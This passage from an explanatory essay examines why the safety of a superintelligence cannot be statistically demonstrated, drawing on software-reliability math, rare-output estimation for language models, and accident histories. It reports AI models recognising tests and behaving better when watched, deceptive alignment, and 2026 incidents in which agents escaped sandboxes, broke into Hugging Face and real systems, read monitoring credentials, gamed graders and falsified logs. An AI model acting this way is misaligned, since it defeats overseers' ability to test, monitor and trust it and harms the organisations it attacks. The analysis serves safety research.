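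Systems that receive inputs infrequently can be easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing would be enough for the same target if a program received only one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so checking inputs at that speed would save no time. It might save time for an AI that made one important decision a day, but only if testers could quickly simulate what each decision would lead to.

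Faster computers have since made long simulated tests more practical. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. More simulation shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks each answer judges it correctly. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

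Very reliable software may still be possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year for a long time, until a large outage in 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were from years of use in many places. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that designers who achieved an extremely low failure rate would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Developers of a superintelligence would need to know its failure rate before releasing it.

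### What prior evidence and redundancy add

Engineers rarely begin a test in complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine what they already believe with the results. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no useful prior belief, who has watched a system run for a time t0 without failure, should give it a probability of

t0 / (t0 + t)

of running for a further time t without failure. A system that has run for one clean year has an even chance of lasting another. To justify 99.9 percent confidence in the next year, the observer would need 999 clean years.

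A strong prior belief can reduce the amount of testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. In one example, engineers can test a system for only a thousand hours but want to show that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, they have to more or less believe it before they start testing.

That belief could come from the record of the development method. Suppose every product a team has built with the method has met its safety target. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will also meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. After ten successes it is 11/12, which leaves an 8 percent chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which would be doubtful for the first superintelligence even if its developers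 had built many safe systems before it. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found the improvement too small to provide the confidence needed.

Redundancy seems more promising, but it is difficult to show that redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

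A test with no joint failures would not establish that versions fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were instead once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see one. They would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

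Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to avoid depending on evidence that nobody can collect. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, designers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 uses on average, so any further safety had to come from separate protection. This approach suits an AI system whose mistakes other equipment can contain, but it is much harder to apply to a superintelligence that might be able to defeat that equipment.

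### Estimating failures that nobody has observed

The rule of three uses only whether the system failed in each trial. Tests of language models can provide more information, because the models choose their words partly at random and researchers can measure how close a model came to giving a harmful answer.

A single refusal can be misleading, because a model may still comply when the same request is repeated many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

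In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such small probabilities to predict failures in larger samples. They defined a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows.

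Suppose the most effective prompt in a set of 10 succeeds once in 9 million attempts, the most effective in 100 once in 3,000, and the most effective in 1,000 once in 55. The natural logarithms of 9 million, 3,000 and 55 are about 16, 8 and 4, so the logarithm halves each time the set becomes ten times larger. If the trend continues, the most effective of 10,000 prompts will succeed about once in seven attempts. Researchers can measure even the smallest of these probabilities without making millions of attempts, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a particular answer gives the probability of that answer.

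Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a sample and extended it. They tested the forecasts on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but their average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

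They also generated 100,000 instructions that assigned a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

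The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but nobody can check this without generating the larger sample. In a related experiment, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and longer forecasts had larger errors. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the sample, which would not be true of prompts from attackers who learn from their failures.

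Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, tried the harder task of estimating the probability of an output that may never appear in the sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* describes their tests on very small models, in which they estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular word or word fragment. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model on about 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the outputs even once.

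Researchers have compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling favors inputs that are likely to cause the output, then corrects for the bias. If a triggering input is 1,000 times as common in the special sample as in normal use, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Activation extrapolation examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real cases into about 4 billion artificial ones, assuming the two parts vary independently.

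Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which is not always feasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its input. Finding an input with a particular fingerprint is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate how often that fingerprint will occur by treating fingerprints as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use the model's internal workings.

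Several groups extended this work in 2026. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. At each stage, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the rare output, copies them, and varies the copies before moving to the next stage. On the same small models, importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, and Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations tended to overestimate them. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another and included some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu note that safety auditors might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, since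 a false alarm does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They altered a model's activations so that it refused less often, sampled its answers, and then corrected for the alteration. This matched the results of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and devote more of the sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability on small and large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the field as "still in its infancy".

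A twentyfold saving is valuable for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but it would cut a 340,000-year test only to 17,000 years. All these methods also require someone to specify the failure in advance and have a way to recognize it. That is possible for a harmful recipe, but much harder for a long plan whose effects appear only later. Wu and Hilton say the behaviors they really worry about involve long sequences of output or interaction with the outside world, which their experiments did not cover.

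### When the tests differ from real use

Even 3 million trials without a failure give no useful bound on the real failure rate if the trials differ from real use in a way that affects safety. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the system fails at one in 100 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, however well it does on the other tasks. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in a wrong bound.

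Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A more capable AI would also encounter situations that its own actions had created, such as businesses reorganized around it, and no test set could have sampled these beforehand.

If developers retrain a model every few months, the old version's clean trials are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem about repairs, but it is larger for retraining, which can change a model's behavior everywhere at once. New capabilities make the problem worse, because a model that never broke out of a test environment only because it lacked the ability provides little evidence about a successor that has it.

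The most troubling possibility is that the system can tell when someone is testing it. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. The rule of three would then bound the failure rate only during tests. They suggest testing on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to everything the model might meet in use. A method for estimating rare outputs could then look for catastrophic behavior anywhere in that distribution. This would require much better estimation methods than exist now, and a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

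Current models sometimes recognize tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, examines training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. Across the paper's tests, the training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But in one experimental training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Models also broke rules less often when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behavior.

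The model could recognize a test and behave the same way regardless, so the 20.6 percent figure does not mean that it would have misbehaved in a fifth of real situations. The figure may understate how often the model recognized tests, because it leaves out any suspicion the model did not write down.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's behavior during a test is unreliable evidence, researchers can try to examine the process that produces the behavior. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network is computing by studying its activations and the connections between them. The main safety benefit is that this might reveal a dangerous goal the model has not yet acted on.

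Some results are encouraging. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for activation patterns associated with recognizing artificial scenarios. When its researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests. This let them partly measure how much its good behavior depended on recognizing the test, which they could not have learned from its behavior alone. Experiments by Angell and colleagues in 2026 also show that altering a model's activations can change how readily it gives harmful answers.

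In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability tools and other methods, such as searching the training data. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This result is also encouraging, and it suggests that access to more than a model's answers is valuable. But the successful teams had several advantages, so we can't tell from their success how much interpretability contributed.

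Looking inside a model still requires assumptions about what its activations mean. Parulekar and Liu had to assume a mathematical form for how activations vary. They traced some of their worst underestimates to places where the real activations did not fit that form, even though the models were tiny and they knew the true probabilities. Similarly, a researcher who suppresses a pattern linked to test recognition can't be sure that the model has no other way to recognize a test. Finding a dangerous mechanism is strong evidence of danger, but failing to find one is evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found such a mechanism had it existed.

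Interpretability could still provide evidence that clean trials cannot. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system fails rarely from evidence that it contains no fault of a given kind. If researchers could show that a model had no mechanism for distinguishing tests from real use, its clean record would be much stronger evidence of safety, because the model could not have been behaving well just for the test. The conclusion would still depend on the chance that the researchers had overlooked something, as with any safety argument.

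That chance is hard to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one dangerous model in 1,000, researchers would need it to catch all of about 3,000 independent, representative examples. They can create examples by training models to have hidden goals, as Marks and colleagues did, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. There are no examples of a dangerous superintelligence, and researchers could not safely collect any.

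## Accident records of hazardous technologies and of AI systems since 2025

Spacecraft, nuclear reactors and airliners have accident records, unlike superintelligence. Experts had estimated the risk of some of these technologies, so the records show how reliable such estimates have been.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

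The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights was about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39 percent on the engineers'. For the 110 flights after Challenger, the chance of at least one loss was 0.1 percent on the managers' figure and 67 percent on the engineers'.

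Two losses are too few to give a precise rate. They are statistically compatible with any constant risk per flight between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 550, which rules out the managers' estimate but doesn't show that the engineers' was exactly right. The risk also changed over time. Looking back near the end of the program, NASA analysts estimated it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones.

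The managers' confidence came partly from earlier successes. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss could show only that the risk per flight was below about one in eight. On some of those flights, hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On one, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage showed that the engineers did not fully understand them. A seal failed on the next flight, which launched on a cold January morning.

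NASA redesigned the seals, and they never caused another disaster. Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had struck Shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident. Its analysts traced chains of failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a failed emergency pump, and combined the probabilities of the individual failures. They estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year.

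The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one meltdown. Five reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Including partial meltdowns in small or experimental reactors would raise the count.

How strongly this counts against the calculation depends on how one counts Fukushima. If all five failures were independent, the chance of so many when only one was expected would be about 0.4 percent. But a single tsunami caused three of them. Counting those three as one accident leaves three accidents in total, and the chance of at least that many is about 8 percent, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The study also covered only American reactors, which have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the calculation was right,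 the chance of at least one was 22 percent. The nuclear record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, but it is much weaker evidence of error than the Shuttle's record. It provides no test of the figures of one in a million or less that designers now calculate for some new reactors.

Fukushima also shows why such calculations can go wrong. The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, and only one was still supplying power after the tsunami. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of 12 particular generators all failing would be 1 in 10^24. But the same water could reach most of the generators and the electrical panels they depended on. The surviving generator was in a different building and needed no seawater for cooling. It kept two of the plant's six reactors, Units 5 and 6, safe.

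At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the staff there had made the same mistake while the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The containment building there did hold, and very little radiation escaped.

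### How aviation became safer

Commercial aviation began as a dangerous technology and became very safe, though not perfectly safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per boarding was about 1 in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977, and 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. A 2014 study by the insurer Allianz found a larger improvement since the first jets, from 40 fatal accidents per million departures in the United States in 1959 to about 0.1 by the time of the study. In 2025, however, a collision near Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260.

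Much of this progress came from studying accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin, as happens in flight, until the metal cracked. Designers of later aircraft used what the investigators had learned about metal fatigue. Investigators now have flight recorders, and in many countries they work for agencies independent of the airlines and manufacturers. Pilots can also report mistakes in confidence, so airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes.

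Manufacturers build hundreds or thousands of nearly identical aircraft and airlines fly them for decades, so a fix made after one accident can protect the whole fleet. New designs can still bring new faults. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing began work on a correction after the first crash, but airlines kept flying the aircraft.

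A superintelligence might offer few of these advantages, since nobody could investigate an accident that caused human extinction. People can survive and study accidents with weaker AI systems, but developers keep replacing those systems, and a new model may fail differently from the old one. An AI may also change its behavior when it recognizes a test, unlike a crack in a fuselage under inspection.

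### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI developers now have a record of survivable accidents too. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold has listed 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this list, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many incidents companies did not disclose.

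The largest known case began with safety testing in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards used in its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, away from one another.

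Both kinds of isolation failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The non-profit evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

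The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Many agents had obtained the required answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their results.

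The safeguards shared causes of failure, as the generators at Fukushima did. Agents in separate sandboxes used the same internal service, and its weaknesses undermined their isolation from both the internet and one another. OpenAI used monitors elsewhere in the company to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. The intruders could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same intrusion therefore reached both the barriers and part of the system that monitored them. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal and advises against assuming that any single one is fully robust.

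OpenAI had also missed chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity tests, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue. A service that the agents had compromised broke down on July 4. The security team repaired it, but the team's leaders did not realize how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on July 7.

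The break-in followed within a week. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be the attackers until July 20. As at Three Mile Island, people in one part of an organization had seen the danger, but those who most needed to understand it had not.

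OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but developers can more easily detect a kind of attack they have already studied than an unfamiliar one. The alert in June also shows that a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

OpenAI agents have since caused at least one other incident outside the company. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes how an agent bypassed the access controls on a government statistics website and accessed non-public files. The agent did not reach any patient records.

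### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access. The test environment should have been isolated, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, nobody had isolated it.

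In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense". Its monitoring had not adequately covered tests, especially those run by outside companies. The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so they could not have been relying on isolation to stop it.

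Anthropic had also missed an incident in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. It discovered the incident about seven months later, in August, while collecting records for METR. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar had already criticized Anthropic for taking about three months to detect what was then the earliest known case.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them mainly as operational failures, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing the task, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only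 when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real, but it continued in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught these incidents. Its live monitors did well, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A fault in the model thus caused a second safeguard to fail. This is an example from a real system of the dependence between safeguards that Cappelen and colleagues' four-layer calculation has to allow for.

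### Investigating AI accidents

AI accidents should be easier to investigate than plane crashes in one respect, because developers can keep a record of everything an agent did and wrote and can rerun the same model from any point. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious as the four it had identified.

The amount of material is an obstacle, however. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records they examined, whereas an airliner cannot edit its own flight recorder. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its automatic graders and monitors receive, but a more capable system might tamper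 more successfully.

Investigators also depend on the companies they investigate. OpenAI set the date range for METR's study and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behavior.

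CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees now have roughly the same access to Anthropic's models as the company's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. This brings Anthropic closer to aviation practice, although it chose to grant the access, whereas an airline cannot refuse a crash investigation.

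Other companies can learn much less from an incident if developers withhold the details. In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in only 24 percent of cases and identified the exact model and version in 12 percent.

### Failure rates and repairs

The incidents are good evidence that safeguards can share causes of failure and that developers can be slow to notice these failures. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But in a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, the same model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The first figure averages over many tasks and several models, while the second describes one model in a situation that encouraged misbehavior. Neither is a sound estimate of the failure rate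 of a superintelligence, which would have different abilities and face different situations.

The incidents also don't show that the faults can't be fixed. Developers can check before a test that the environment has no internet connection. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time, down from 80 percent. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and supporting software used in the public version of ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise its surroundings in the same cybersecurity test. OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training that had rewarded models for cheating, which developers can correct.

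It is less clear whether repairs like these will be enough. NASA's new seals worked, but they could not have saved Columbia. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not predicted misbehavior as serious as that of Mythos 5, and the company thinks its tests probably still have gaps.

People could also intervene after the other safeguards had failed. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, and by July 25 it had ended all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI found many attempts to fool the automatic graders but little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers. Shutting down a superintelligence that resisted would be much harder, and the 2026 incidents provide almost no evidence about whether anyone could do it.

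## Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Superintelligence has no accident record, so estimates of its risk usually come from experts. Campaigners for a halt rarely argue from a near-zero probability. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In September 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported the proposal alongside an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10 percent.

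Figures this high support the inadequacy claim, not the policy claim. Critics dispute whether these estimates are reliable, but even they agree that a reliable figure of 10 percent over a few decades would make the issue a top priority.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Scher's figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, the project has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. After it removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

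The project asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants of it, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Scher's summary is a little too strong, because the researchers' answers also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

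The median rose from 5 percent in the 2023 survey to 10 percent a year later, but researchers' opinions probably changed much less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of them say 10 or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reported that between 38 and 51 percent already did so in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. The mean answer to the main question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

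Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 10 percent among researchers asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That is twice the median for the main question, which covered AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI might cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the medians are inconsistent if treated as estimates from a single group. Another question asked researchers to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. They gave an average of 9 percent to "extremely bad" effects such as extinction, little more than half the mean for the main question.

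The format of the answer can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Someone who has never thought in terms of very small probabilities may choose 5 percent because it seems small.

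Low response rates are another weakness. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that only 15 percent had responded to the 2023 survey, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but worried members of each group may still have been keener to take part. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely as the rest to respond in 2024, they would make up about 34 percent of the field instead of 51 percent, and the median estimate would fall below 10 percent. About a third of the field would still be giving a figure that would be intolerable for an aircraft.

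The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and journals AI Impacts used. Its answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and predate the break-ins of 2026. Researchers can also give high estimates without extinction being their main concern. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

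A smaller survey from October 2026 is harder to interpret because its answers can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. But one person may call a 2 percent chance somewhat plausible while another reserves the phrase for 40 percent, and a major risk may never lead to any harm. More than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

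The word "catastrophic" can also mislead, because it can include outcomes far less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion.

### The same question put to language models

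Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' main question. Their median answer was also 10 percent. The models' answers varied far less than those of the researchers in 2023. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent for the models and from 0 to 70 percent for the researchers.

This agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which include published surveys, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and a more capable model may have learned more of what people have written. People can also repeat one another's estimates, and once 10 percent has become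 the familiar figure, a researcher who repeats it adds less information than one who reached it independently.

### A tournament that changed few minds

Surveys collect quick answers from people who may have thought little about the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a more demanding method, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained them, and had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

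The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. These figures appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the groups after months of argument, with the widest disagreement over AI. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk, and the gap was wider. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent.

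Part of the disagreement was about how fast AI would improve, and some of those predictions have now been tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

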